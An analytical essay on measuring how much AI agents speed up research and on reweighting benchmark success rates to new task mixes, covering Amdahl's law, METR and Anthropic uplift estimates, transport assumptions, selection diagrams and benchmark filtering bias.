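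There is almost no evidence on coordination. Benchmark tasks are mostly self-contained, and none of these tests requires an agent to persuade a colleague to give up computing time. If coordination takes 20% of working time and the agent's success rate on it could be anything from 0 to 100%, the weighted average could vary by 20 percentage points, however precisely testers measure the other strata.

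### Why a weighted average may answer the wrong question

A weighted success rate estimates how much of the work an agent can do. People worried about AI research usually want to know how much agents would speed it up, which depends heavily on the parts agents can't do.

Suppose a project takes 100 hours of work and agents make 80 of those hours ten times faster. The 80 hours shrink to 8 and the other 20 stay as they were, so the project takes 28 hours and goes about 3.6 times faster. In general, if Wₛ is a stratum's share of working time before the change and kₛ is the factor by which it speeds up, the speed-up of the whole is

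S = 1 / Σ (Wₛ / kₛ)

which here is 1 / (0.2 + 0.08). Averaging the two factors with the same weights would give 8.2, more than twice the right answer. Even if agents did their 80 hours instantly, the project would go only five times faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and it makes the size of the slow stratum very important. If 10% of the work doesn't change, the whole goes 5.3 times faster, and if 30% doesn't change, only 2.7 times.

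Benchmarks report success rates, so using the formula requires a way to turn them into speed-ups. In the simplest case, a researcher gives a task to an agent, spends a fraction c of the usual time checking the result, and does the whole task by hand if the agent has failed. The expected time is c + (1 − p) of the original, where p is the agent's success rate, so the speed-up is

k = 1 / (c + 1 − p)

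An agent whose success rate is below c makes the researcher slower. If checking takes the same fraction of time in every stratum, the same expression holds exactly for the strata combined, with the time-weighted average success rate in place of p. But small errors in that average have large effects on the estimated speedup. With c at 10%, research goes 2.5 times as fast if the average success rate is 70%, 3.3 times as fast if it is 80%, and 5 times as fast if it is 90%.

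This calculation assumes that checking catches every failure and that staff hours limit progress. The second assumption is often false. If an experiment takes a day to code and five days to run, coding it ten times faster cuts the total from 6 days to 5.1, a speed-up of less than 1.2 times. A forecast of how fast a laboratory advances therefore needs each activity's share of elapsed time, including time spent waiting for computers, which a survey of working hours doesn't measure.

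At Anthropic, human review became one such limit as agents wrote more code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* calls this a textbook case of Amdahl's law. Anthropic responded by having Claude review every proposed change as well. A retrospective test found that the automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's chat service.

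### Weights that move

That response is an example of the main objection to the bottleneck calculation, that people reorganise their work around whatever is slow. The calculation holds the mix of work fixed, but adopting AI changes that mix in two ways.

One change is purely arithmetical. In the 100-hour project, the work that agents can't speed up takes 20% of the time before they arrive and 20 of 28 hours, or 71%, afterwards. An analyst who surveyed staff after adoption and put 71% into the formula would get a speed-up of 1.3 instead of 3.6. Shares measured after adoption need a different formula:

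S = Σ Vₛ kₛ

where Vₛ is the stratum's share of the new, shorter working time. That gives 0.29 × 10 + 0.71 × 1, which is again about 3.6. So a table of weights is useless for this purpose unless it says when the survey took place and which AI tools the staff were using.

People also change what they choose to do. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that an Anthropic researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because coding up a single idea took a day or two, but with AI's help they now try far more ideas. Suppose the 100-hour project had consisted of 20 hours of careful thought and four experiments of 20 hours each. Once an experiment takes two hours, the team might think for only six hours, run nine experiments and reach the same finding in 24 hours. That is 4.2 times as fast as before, compared with 3.6 times if the team had still thought for 20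 hours and run four experiments.

The fixed-mix figure is therefore a minimum in this example, because the team could have kept working the old way. But the team gains less from reorganising than one might hope, and nine experiments use more than twice the computing power of four. If computing power is scarce, the team may have to delay the extra experiments.

Measuring new work by how long it would once have taken can also overstate the gain. Six hours of thought and nine experiments would once have taken 186 hours, which suggests a speed-up of 7.75, but nobody would have worked that way when experiments were slow. Anthropic reports, for example, that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, but Anthropic counts this as work that otherwise wouldn't have happened,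 so the fixes didn't save four years of work.

How far reorganisation can go depends on whether more experiments can replace better choices. Anthropic argues that they mostly can, because AI advances mainly by scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. The failures in Epoch AI's test and METR's evaluation-design task are evidence against relying on that. In Epoch AI's test, the agents had plenty of experiments and still didn't find the method. METR, which had access to the internal data, saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop research from speeding up further. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of particular bottlenecks (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*), so outsiders can't use it to settle the question.

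Hiring also changes the weights. Wilmers and colleagues found that junior technical positions make up a smaller share of Anthropic's hiring than before, and that its managers increasingly look for autonomy and judgment over technical expertise. A laboratory staffed this way will spend more of its human hours choosing experiments, the stratum where the evidence about agents conflicts most.

### Measuring the speed-up directly

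An evaluator can avoid many of these problems by timing people at work, but also needs timings for similar work done without AI, which are hard to get. METR's first trial, which used data from February to June 2025, found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower. When METR began a larger trial that August, many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) concluded that this probably biased the estimated speed-up downwards. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

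A pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the refusals by giving every participant an AI. METR randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave each of them eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

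This comparison is cleaner than a survey, but narrow. It measures the gain from one model to another, so it doesn't show how much faster people work with AI than without it. The task also has a fixed goal and a score that a computer can check, so it belongs to the stratum where agents already do best. If such work took 40% of a laboratory's time and nothing else changed, doing it 1.8 times faster would make the laboratory's work as a whole only 1.2 times faster.

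Staff polls give much larger numbers. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. The question asked only about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. This guards against crediting AI with all the time that new kinds of work would have taken without it, but Anthropic still thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In informal emoji polls of staff in October, the average answer for the company's most capable internal model was about 12 times, according to Brinsa.

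METR has long distrusted such surveys. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected to the survey's sample size, question framing and coarse answer options, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

METR's assessment of Anthropic measured the whole company's output. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were getting better at clearly specified tasks at roughly double the pace seen between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times that pace wouldn't have surprised them. The main public evidence is a composite of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

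METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. But one researcher it interviewed named hiring as probably the biggest factor. The gap between 12 and 2 exists partly because staff were describing their own work, while METR was measuring the company's progress, which also depends on training runs and on whether the extra experiments produce anything useful. METR's measure consists of benchmark scores, so it has the same bias towards checkable tasks that reweighting is meant to correct.

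These differences have practical consequences. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

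Testers could estimate kₛ in the bottleneck formula by repeating METR's pilot with tasks from every stratum. This would be slow for choosing and interpreting experiments, because judges might need months to learn whether a choice was good. For coordination, testers would have to study whole teams, because one person can't speed up a meeting alone.

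## The assumptions that let a result carry over to a new task mix

Reweighting requires knowing how an economy or a laboratory divides its working time among kinds of tasks, and how often the agent succeeds at each kind. Usually nobody has measured the agent's success rates on the target tasks, so reweighting uses the benchmark success rate for each kind of task instead. This substitution works only if several assumptions hold.

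### The transport formula

Let x stand for a task's recorded features, such as its domain and length, and let P\*(x) be the share of the target that has those features. The agent's success on the whole target is

Σ P\*(x) × (success on target tasks with features x, in real use)

where the sum runs over every combination of features. This is arithmetic and assumes nothing, provided that the success rates and the shares count tasks in the same way, for example by working time. If the agent has the same tools in the benchmark as in real use, and testers score it the same way, the sum equals

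Σ P\*(x) × (success on target tasks with features x, under benchmark conditions)

If benchmark tasks with features x are also, on average, as hard for the agent as target tasks with features x, it equals

Σ P\*(x) × (success on benchmark tasks with features x)

This last line is the transport formula, and an analyst can calculate it without running the agent on any target tasks. It relies on exchangeability, which means that tasks with the same features have the same average success in the benchmark and the target mix. Machine-learning researchers call this situation covariate shift, because the mix of features changes but success given the features does not. The formula also needs overlap, which means that the benchmark includes every kind of task in the target mix, since a missing kind would have no benchmark success rate to use. Finally, it needs the true share of each kind of task in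 the target mix, and features recorded the same way in both sets.

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, trace this calculation to demographers who were "standardizing" rates more than a century ago. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, use it to compute what they call deployment-weighted scores. They weight each benchmark item by its density ratio, which is how common that kind of item is in deployment relative to the benchmark.

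### Where each assumption holds and fails

One assumption is that the agent, tools and scoring stay the same, as when a company runs the agent in the testers' scaffold with the testers' budget and accepts its code whenever the same test program passes. They often differ in practice. In *AGORA*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 362 questions, each of which an agent can answer from one of eight collections of workplace documents. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 54.8% to 38.5% when they gave it all the collections at once, so a firm that keeps its files in one archive might see the lower figure from the same model. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that using the same name for different setups hides such changes. For example, a developer and a customer may both refer to "the model", but the customer's version may come with a search tool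 and a lawyer who checks the answers.

Scoring rules can differ just as much. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026), a study of ten agent benchmarks, counts a task as solved if the agent succeeds in at least half of its repeated runs. About a third of the repeated results mix successes and failures. An agent that succeeds in 60% of its runs on each task would score 100% under that rule, but a customer who runs it once per task would see about 60% of the tasks solved.

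Exchangeability is plausible when the benchmark is a random sample of a software team's past bug reports and the target is the same team's next few months of reports, grouped by type and length. It is implausible for much legal work. A two-hour benchmark task might ask which of 40 contracts contain a certain clause, while a lawyer's two-hour task might be deciding which clauses a client should concede. Both tasks would fall in the same "legal, two hours" group. On most of METR's two-hour tasks, GPT-5 either succeeds consistently or fails consistently, so tasks with the same label can differ greatly in how hard they are for an agent.

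The assumption concerns only averages, so individual tasks don't have to match. If the agent scores 10 points lower on the target's legal tasks than on the benchmark's, and law is 20% of the target, the estimate is 2 points too high unless another error offsets it. An analyst with no results from the target cannot detect this error. Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population*, call the equivalent condition in medicine "a strong and untestable assumption".

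*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) divides the difference between two sets of texts into a part a model can observe and a part it can't. The unobservable part includes facts outside the text, such as who wrote it, and details lost in the model's numerical summary of the text. Reweighting corrects only for the observable part, and the paper warns that the unobservable part can make estimates too optimistic. The same problem arises when a language model sorts tasks into strata from short descriptions.

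Overlap requires the benchmark to include every type of task in the target mix. A benchmark that is 90% programming and 10% writing meets this requirement for a target that is half of each, because the analyst has results for both. A benchmark with no coordination tasks fails it for an AI laboratory whose target mix includes coordination. The benchmark can also include types of task that the target lacks, since these get zero weight.

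An analyst can deal with missing overlap by narrowing the target, for example to the 80% of a laboratory's work that isn't coordination, and stating that limit. Degtiar and Rose (2021) note in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* that a statistical model can also replace overlap by predicting results for the missing tasks. METR's curve, for example, gives a success rate for a 100-hour task even if the longest benchmark task takes 20 hours, but that rate depends on the curve keeping its shape beyond 20 hours.

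Recording features the same way is easiest if the same people label both sets of tasks without knowing which set each task belongs to. Task length, for example, could be measured inconsistently, because METR's human times come from people who are new to the tasks, whereas an employer would probably record how long its own staff take on work they know well. Suppose an office's tasks would take METR's testers two hours but the office's staff 30 minutes. If an agent has a one-hour time horizon, and its odds of success are 60 to t on a task that takes METR's testers t minutes, it would complete a third of the office's tasks. An analyst who looks up the benchmark success rate for 30-minute tasks would predict two thirds.

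An insurer with a stable business and years of complete claim logs knows its target shares almost exactly. An error in the shares changes the estimate in proportion to the gap in success rates between strata. For agent A, whose two success rates are 50 points apart, overstating programming's share by 10 points raises the estimate by 5 points. Shares are least reliable for open-ended use, where what people ask depends on the interface and on the agent's earlier answers. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that writing down a distribution for such requests doesn't show that future requests will follow it.

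When an estimate is wrong, the error alone doesn't show which of these assumptions failed. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models used as graders, therefore does not conclude that exchangeability was violated just because one set of estimated weights failed.

### Selection diagrams

Pearl and Bareinboim developed a method for finding which features an analyst must adjust for. The analyst starts with a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second. The analyst then creates a selection diagram by adding a marker that points to each variable whose mechanism, the process that sets its value, may differ between the two populations. Leaving a variable unmarked is a substantive claim that its mechanism is the same in both populations.

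Their example is a medical trial in Los Angeles whose result someone wants to apply to New York, where people are older. If age changes how people respond and the cities differ only in age, the marker points at age, and the analyst should reweight the age-specific results by New York's ages. In another version, the data include language proficiency but not age. Proficiency rises with age but has no effect on the response. If New Yorkers are the same age as Angelenos but learn the language younger, the marker points at proficiency. The Los Angeles result then applies without adjustment, and reweighting by proficiency would introduce an error. The data can look identical in the two cases, so the analyst has to know why the cities differ. Reweighting by recorded time would introduce the same kind of error for the office whose staff record shorter times, because its tasks are no easier for the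 agent than the benchmark's two-hour tasks.

The analyst must choose features that, when held fixed, leave no open route between a marker and the outcome. Holding a variable fixed closes a route that passes through it, unless two arrows on the route meet head to head at that variable. In that case, the route is closed until the analyst holds the variable fixed.

A simple diagram for agent evaluation could have these arrows:

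| Cause | What it affects | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Length, clarity of specification, ease of grading, training effort, success | Fields of work differ in all of these |
| Length | Training effort, success | Long tasks cost more to train on and leave more room for mistakes |
| Clarity of specification | Ease of grading, success | Vague requests are hard to mark and easy to misread |
| Ease of grading | Training effort, success | Developers can train on tasks that a computer marks, and agents can use tests to check their own work |
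| Training effort | Success | Agents do better on kinds of task they have practised |

Benchmarks contain more programming than most target task mixes, and their tasks tend to be clearer and easier to grade. The markers that show where the benchmark and target differ therefore belong on domain, length, clarity and ease of grading. If those are the only markers, adjusting for these four features is enough. The analyst doesn't need to know how much developers trained on each kind of task, because every route from a marker through training effort also passes through one of the four features.

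If an analyst leaves out ease of grading, a path stays open from its marker to success. Even with perfect weights for domain and length, the estimate would then be too high if the target's tasks are harder to grade than benchmark tasks of the same domain, length and clarity. An analyst can also use the diagram to find features that don't need adjustment. If domain affected success only through length, clarity and ease of grading, adjusting for those three would be enough.

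Other markers are harder to adjust for. Developers may train more on tasks that resemble a popular benchmark than on equally gradable office work. A marker then points at training effort, so the analyst has to adjust for that too, but outsiders rarely have the data. A marker on success means that the agent's chance of completing a task differs between the benchmark and the new mix even when everything else in the diagram is the same, perhaps because the tools or the scoring differ. No adjustment can fix this. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2025) shows that when the mechanism behind the outcome may differ in any way, source data don't help, and accuracy depends on how much target data is available.

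A hidden cause can create a similar problem. Suppose some tasks depend on unwritten background knowledge, which makes their instructions vaguer and the agent more likely to fail. Clarity has a marker because benchmark builders write more carefully than managers do. A benchmark task that is vague despite that care probably depends on a lot of background knowledge, while an equally vague office request may just have been written hastily. Comparing equally vague tasks would then be misleading, even if the two sets depended on background knowledge equally often overall. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) shows that adding one hidden cause of this kind to an otherwise favourable diagram can make a result impossible to carry over.

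Analysts could reasonably disagree about most of these arrows. Pearl and Bareinboim concede that knowing which mechanisms two populations share is harder than drawing a causal diagram for one. But a critic can more easily object to a particular arrow or missing marker in a diagram than to a general statement that the benchmark is "representative".

### Levels and differences

Most of this theory comes from medicine, where researchers want to carry over a treatment effect, the difference between outcomes with and without a treatment. A feature that shifts both outcomes equally doesn't change this difference, so researchers only need to account for effect modifiers, the features that do change it. Dahabreh and colleagues show that a weaker form of exchangeability is enough to carry over the effect, but not the average outcome with or without the treatment.

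An agent's success rate is an average outcome, so it needs the stronger form of the assumption. Every feature that affects success and differs between benchmark and target matters. Suppose agent C succeeds on 50% of tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge and 70% of other tasks, while agent D succeeds on 40% and 60%. If no benchmark tasks depend on unwritten knowledge and half of the target tasks do, C's 10-point lead carries over exactly, but both agents' success rates are 10 points lower on the target than on the benchmark.

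In principle, someone who only wants to know which of two agents is better could therefore use fewer features. Agent evaluations have an advantage over drug trials because both agents can attempt every task, whereas a trial normally has to compare different groups of patients. Zhang and colleagues use this to estimate the gap between two models directly from both models' results on the same items.

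In practice the saving is probably small, because success rates can't go below 0% or above 100%, so gaps between agents shrink near both limits. If two agents have time horizons of one and two hours and success rates that follow equally steep curves, the better one leads by 17 percentage points on one-hour tasks, 7 on ten-minute tasks and 5 on 16-hour tasks. The gap therefore depends on task length, even though the better agent's odds of success are always twice as high.

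The gap can also vary by domain. On the *AGORA* questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat GPT-5.5 by 34 points in business but trailed it by 11 to 13 in finance, law and technology. Each of those deficits could be due to chance, since each is based on 35 to 55 questions, but the lead in business is probably too large to be.

### Selecting tasks by their results

Benchmark builders often discard tasks that current models can do, because such tasks don't help tell good models apart. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) wrote 599 candidate tasks, found that leading models scored high on them, and kept the ten groups of tasks on which three of those models did worst. This is sensible for ranking new models, but it makes the transport formula invalid.

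Suppose a candidate pool has 1,000 programming tasks and 1,000 writing tasks, and represents the target well within each stratum. Each task is either easy or hard, and 800 of the programming tasks and 400 of the writing tasks are easy, but nobody has recorded which ones. An earlier model completes 90% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, while the new agent completes 95% and 50%. Among tasks of equal difficulty, the two models' results are independent. The benchmark builder keeps only the tasks that the earlier model failed, which are 260 programming tasks (80 easy and 180 hard) and 580 writing tasks (40 easy and 540 hard).

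| | New agent's success on all candidates | New agent's success on kept tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 86% | 64% |
| Writing | 68% | 53% |
| Target of half programming, half writing | 77% | 58% |

The plain average over the kept tasks is 56%. Reweighting those tasks to match the target raises it to 58%, which is still 19 points too low. The estimate is too low because the kept tasks in each stratum are much harder than the target's, even though the weights are correct and both strata have plenty of tasks.

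The filter also exaggerates progress. The earlier model completes 74% of all the programming candidates, so the new agent is 12 points better. On the kept tasks, the earlier model's recorded score is zero, so the new agent looks 64 points better. If the earlier model were run on those tasks again, it would pass about 35% of them, reducing the gap to 29 points. The many mixed results in *Evaluating More with Less* suggest that filtering on a single failure is similarly noisy in real benchmarks.

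Real filters have effects of this size. Guo and colleagues discarded every question that three models all answered correctly, then gave 102 of the discarded questions to two models that had played no part in the filtering. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 92% of them correctly, compared with 59% of the kept questions, and GLM-5.1 answered 95%, compared with 50%. These results are reassuring about what the test was meant to check, which was whether the filter had put its own three models at a disadvantage. But they are a problem for reweighting, because scores on the kept questions understate how well the models would do on the unfiltered set. The filter also removed at least 24 questions in each of agriculture, architecture, business and education, but none in health, law or technology, so comparing scores across domains doesn't show which work is harder.

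Pearl and Bareinboim set this kind of problem aside because their markers represent natural differences between populations, not how someone drew a sample. According to *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics*, an analyst can recover the success rate for tasks with given features from a selected sample only if selection is independent of success when those features are held fixed. In the worked example, recording which tasks are easy would meet this condition. No set of features can meet it if a builder filters tasks using the results of the same agent the analyst wants to assess.

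Builders who save the discarded tasks can correct for the filtering by running the new agent on a random sample of them and weighting the two results by the number of tasks kept and discarded. In the example, the new agent completes 64% of the 260 kept programming tasks and 94% of the 740 discarded ones, which gives the correct weighted average of 86%.

Filtering on failure also concentrates broken tasks, since no model can solve them. If the 2,000 candidates came with another 40 that faulty tests made impossible, all 40 would survive the filter, and their share would rise from 2% to nearly 5%. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026), which examines a benchmark of command-line tasks, argues that a task every model fails is informative only once someone has established why the models fail. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) found that removing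 flawed tasks raised the average score on all five benchmarks it checked. JobBench has the opposite bias to filtering on failure, because it mostly leaves out work that no agent can yet do.

### More features, less overlap

Exchangeability becomes more believable as an analyst records more features, because fewer differences remain hidden. But each extra feature divides the tasks more finely, which makes overlap harder to achieve. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) analysed this tension for comparisons of treated and untreated people, and the same reasoning applies to benchmark and target tasks.

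Suppose a benchmark has 228 tasks, as many as METR's collection. Several independent yes-or-no features, such as "needs judgment" and "has a vague specification", each apply to 20% of its tasks but 60% of target tasks.

| Number of features | Target tasks that have them all | Benchmark tasks that have them all | Expected number among 228 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 20% | 46 |
| 3 | 22% | 0.8% | 2 |
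| 5 | 8% | 0.03% | 0.07 |

With five features, 8% of the target belongs to a stratum that will probably be empty in the benchmark. Overlap technically still holds, because such tasks could occur, but a benchmark would need about 3,000 tasks before we could expect it to include one.

D'Amour and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. Many methods require strict overlap, meaning no combination of features can be more than a certain number of times as common in one group as in the other. If that limit stays fixed while the number of features grows, the average difference between the groups per feature must shrink towards zero, unless the features are strongly correlated. Strict overlap also limits how well anyone can tell the groups apart. For example, if a program could tell benchmark tasks from target tasks with 99% accuracy in an equal mix of the two, some kinds of task would have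 to be at least 50 times as common in the target as in the benchmark.

Overlap is easier to preserve when task features are correlated. Clear tasks, for example, tend to be easy to grade, so adjusting for both clarity and ease of grading splits the tasks less than adjusting for two independent features would. An analyst can also leave out features that don't affect success. File format might separate benchmark tasks from office tasks almost perfectly, but if agents handle every format equally well, adjusting for it would reduce overlap without making exchangeability any more likely.

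## Choosing which features of tasks to adjust for

Because each extra feature makes overlap harder to achieve, an analyst has to pick the few that do most to make benchmark and target tasks interchangeable. A short formula gives the cost of leaving one out. Take a single stratum and a yes-or-no feature that nobody recorded. Suppose the agent succeeds on a share p₁ of tasks with the feature and p₀ of tasks without it, and the feature applies to a share q\* of the target's tasks and q of the benchmark's. The estimate for that stratum is then too high by

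(q\* − q) × (p₀ − p₁)

If vague instructions lower success by 20 points, and 60% of target tasks are vague but only 10% of benchmark tasks are, an estimate that doesn't adjust for vagueness will be 10 points too high. Leaving out a feature causes this error only if the feature affects success and is more common in one set of tasks than in the other, so only such features are worth recording. Most available data on agents' success concern two features, task domain and task length.

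### Domain

The widest gaps between domains appear in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, which compared nine existing benchmarks in July 2025. On software, competition mathematics and science questions, the best models of the time had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more. On OSWorld and WebArena, which test whether an agent can use ordinary computer programs and websites, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. Agents have long since passed all of these figures, but when gaps are this large, an estimate that doesn't adjust for domain can be badly wrong. Assuming METR's usual slope, an agent with a horizon of 100 minutes on software and 2 minutes on computer use would complete 84% of 15-minute software tasks and 15% of 15-minute computer-use tasks.

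The size of the gap is uncertain because METR had only overall scores for some benchmarks. One score can't determine both the horizon and the slope of the curve, so METR assumed the average slope from its own tasks. If an agent completes 10% of a set of four-minute tasks, that slope implies a horizon of 19 seconds. Half the slope would imply 1.5 seconds, and twice the slope would imply 67 seconds.

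A critic of METR also objected in Transformer, a publication about AI, that many of the human times used in the comparison are guesses. For one mathematics contest, a METR researcher who had taken it assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest. This is a serious objection to METR's finding that horizons grow at similar rates in most domains. It matters less for the gap between computer use and software, which would disappear only if the guesses were wrong by a factor of 40 or more.

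Domain may also be a proxy for a more specific feature. OSWorld reports that 75% of the failures examined came from inaccurate mouse clicks. If clicking was the problem, the useful feature to record is whether a task requires a mouse, and an analyst would have to drop that feature once agents could click accurately. METR doubts that clicking is the whole explanation, because agents also did badly on WebArena, where they could read a page's underlying structure as text.

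### Length and price

On METR's software tasks, task length predicts AI success well overall, but Nguyen and Fithian found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are barely harder for AI. Splitting that range into several strata would leave fewer tasks in each without making the comparison fairer.

Even outside that range, tasks of equal length seem to differ widely in how hard they are for a given agent. If an agent's chance of success depended only on task length, and repeated runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs on a single task would be all successes or all failures, but 83% are.

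Other measures of a task's size predict success less well. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, METR found no significant relationship between a job's price and whether OpenAI's o1 could do it, so there is little reason to match tasks on price. Estimating the share of freelance income an agent could earn still requires weighting jobs by price, but if success really is unrelated to price, that share equals the plain success rate.

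Video length is almost as uninformative. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR suspects the gap is small because questions about long videos don't take many more steps to answer than questions about short ones.

### Thousands of office tasks

METR's explanation implies that length should matter less in any job where longer tasks don't involve more steps that depend on each other. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) report the largest test of this in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They started with 18,786 task statements from O\*NET and used GPT-4 to select the 11,768 where a language model might save at least 10% of a worker's time. GPT-5 then wrote specific examples of each task, each about 150 words long and containing all the necessary information.

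The results so far cover 6,648 tasks and 12,078 examples. Each of 41 language models answered a share of the examples in no more than 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated five answers to each example and estimated how long the work would take a person. They were not told that AI had written the answers. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits. Across more than 60,000 ratings, 60% of answers passed.

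| Job family | Success rate | Average human time (hours) | Slope | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 64.9% | 3.8 | −0.06 | 0.07 |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 | −0.14 | 0.07 |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 | −0.28 | 0.06 |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 | −0.29 | 0.06 |
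| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 | 0.07 | 0.20 |

The slope is the change in the log odds of success when a task becomes ten times as long. For all 22 job families together, it is −0.27, so a tenfold increase in length lowers a 60% success rate by about 6.6 percentage points. In 11 of the families, the slope is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Mertens and colleagues estimated a slope of −1.08 from METR's data.

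METR's July 2025 comparison left out benchmarks on which task length predicted failure too weakly. It required that doubling a task's length multiply the odds of failure by at least 1.28 for at least half of the models. In Mertens and colleagues' data the figure is 1.08, and even in the job family with the steepest slope, personal care and service, it is only 1.12. The overall success rate falls to 50% at about 100 hours but reaches 80% only for tasks of less than three seconds, far shorter than any in the survey, so a time horizon gives very little information about performance on work like this.

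Correcting for task length alone fails. Suppose an analyst has results only for computing tasks and wants an estimate for legal ones. Legal tasks take half as long on average, so the curve relating success to length on computing tasks predicts a success rate of about 58%, up from 55.6%. The true rate is 49.8%, so the correction makes the estimate worse. For installation and repair, the correction raises the estimate to about 60%, which closes less than a third of the gap to the true rate of 69%. On the curve for all tasks, legal and repair tasks would have to differ in length a thousandfold to explain the difference in their success rates, but they differ only twofold.

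Adding domain as a feature corrects the averages in this example, but a single length curve shared by all domains would still be wrong. A tenfold change in length matters for management tasks but makes little or no difference for healthcare practitioners' tasks. The analyst would need a separate curve for each domain, which requires many more results. The legal figures come from only 600 ratings of about 120 examples, so the true slope for legal work could easily be as steep as the slope for computing.

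Mertens and colleagues offer one possible reason for the different slopes. Suppose a task that takes a person time T contains N steps that must all go right, with

N = N₀ T^γ

and suppose the logarithm of the number of steps a model can complete before a fatal mistake varies with a spread of σ. With a suitable bell-shaped distribution, the slope on length is −γ/σ. In a field where γ is near zero, longer tasks have hardly any more of these critical steps. A lawyer might spend ten hours reading instead of one before giving the same short piece of advice, for example. If this account is right, the number of dependent steps would be a better feature than hours, but Mertens and colleagues didn't count steps.

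The study's design may also partly explain the flat slopes. A task that fits into 150 words, with an answer of at most 700 words, leaves out much of what makes long projects hard for an agent, such as finding the right files or recovering from an early mistake. The screening also affects the results for each job family. The 69% for installation and repair covers written work such as explaining a fault, so it isn't evidence about physical repairs such as fixing a boiler.

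The success rates come from models released between June 2023 and August 2025, which only wrote text and did not operate software. Newer models in the study improved by similar amounts in most job families, so the ranking of job families may be less out of date than the rates.

### Clarity, feedback and context

Neither study can show how much unwritten context matters. Mertens and colleagues put all the necessary information into the prompt, and METR designed its tasks to need little background knowledge. In the formula for an omitted feature, q is then close to zero, while q\* may be more than half in an ordinary office. The benchmark has no results from which to estimate p₁, so recording the feature in the target wouldn't help. The nearest measurement is from the *AGORA* benchmark, where GPT-5.5 lost 16 points when it had to search eight collections of documents instead of one. That measurement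 covers written context, and context that exists only in a colleague's memory could lower scores more.

Testers have tried to record how clearly tasks are specified. Kwa and colleagues scored each of METR's tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, chosen to represent ways real work differs from benchmark tasks. An analyst could apply the same checklist to a sample of real requests, but not to O\*NET's one-line task statements, which don't show how clearly a manager explained the job.

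Cost of feedback is easier to define, because one can record how much time and money it takes to find out whether an attempt worked. This might take seconds for a unit test and weeks for a training run. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, is harder to apply when success takes long to confirm, so agents have probably had less practice on such tasks. METR notes that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score. Both brackets in the formula may therefore be large, and for AI research this feature may well matter more than dividing engineering tasks more finely by programming language or type of bug.

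### Describing tasks by the abilities they demand

Domain and length indirectly describe what makes a task hard. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou et al., 2025) instead describes each task by the abilities it demands. According to *Scales++* (2025), which builds on the method, the language model GPT-4o uses 18 rubrics to rate each task from 0 to 5 on dimensions such as logical reasoning, verbal expression and understanding other people's minds. An agent's results on the rated tasks show the level of each demand at which it starts to fail, and a statistical model can then predict its success on new tasks from their ratings.

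Reweighting would use the ratings in place of domain. A legal memo and a debugging task with the same ratings would count as the same kind of task. This would be a great advantage where the benchmark and the target mix overlap poorly, because a benchmark with almost no legal work could still support an estimate for a law firm.

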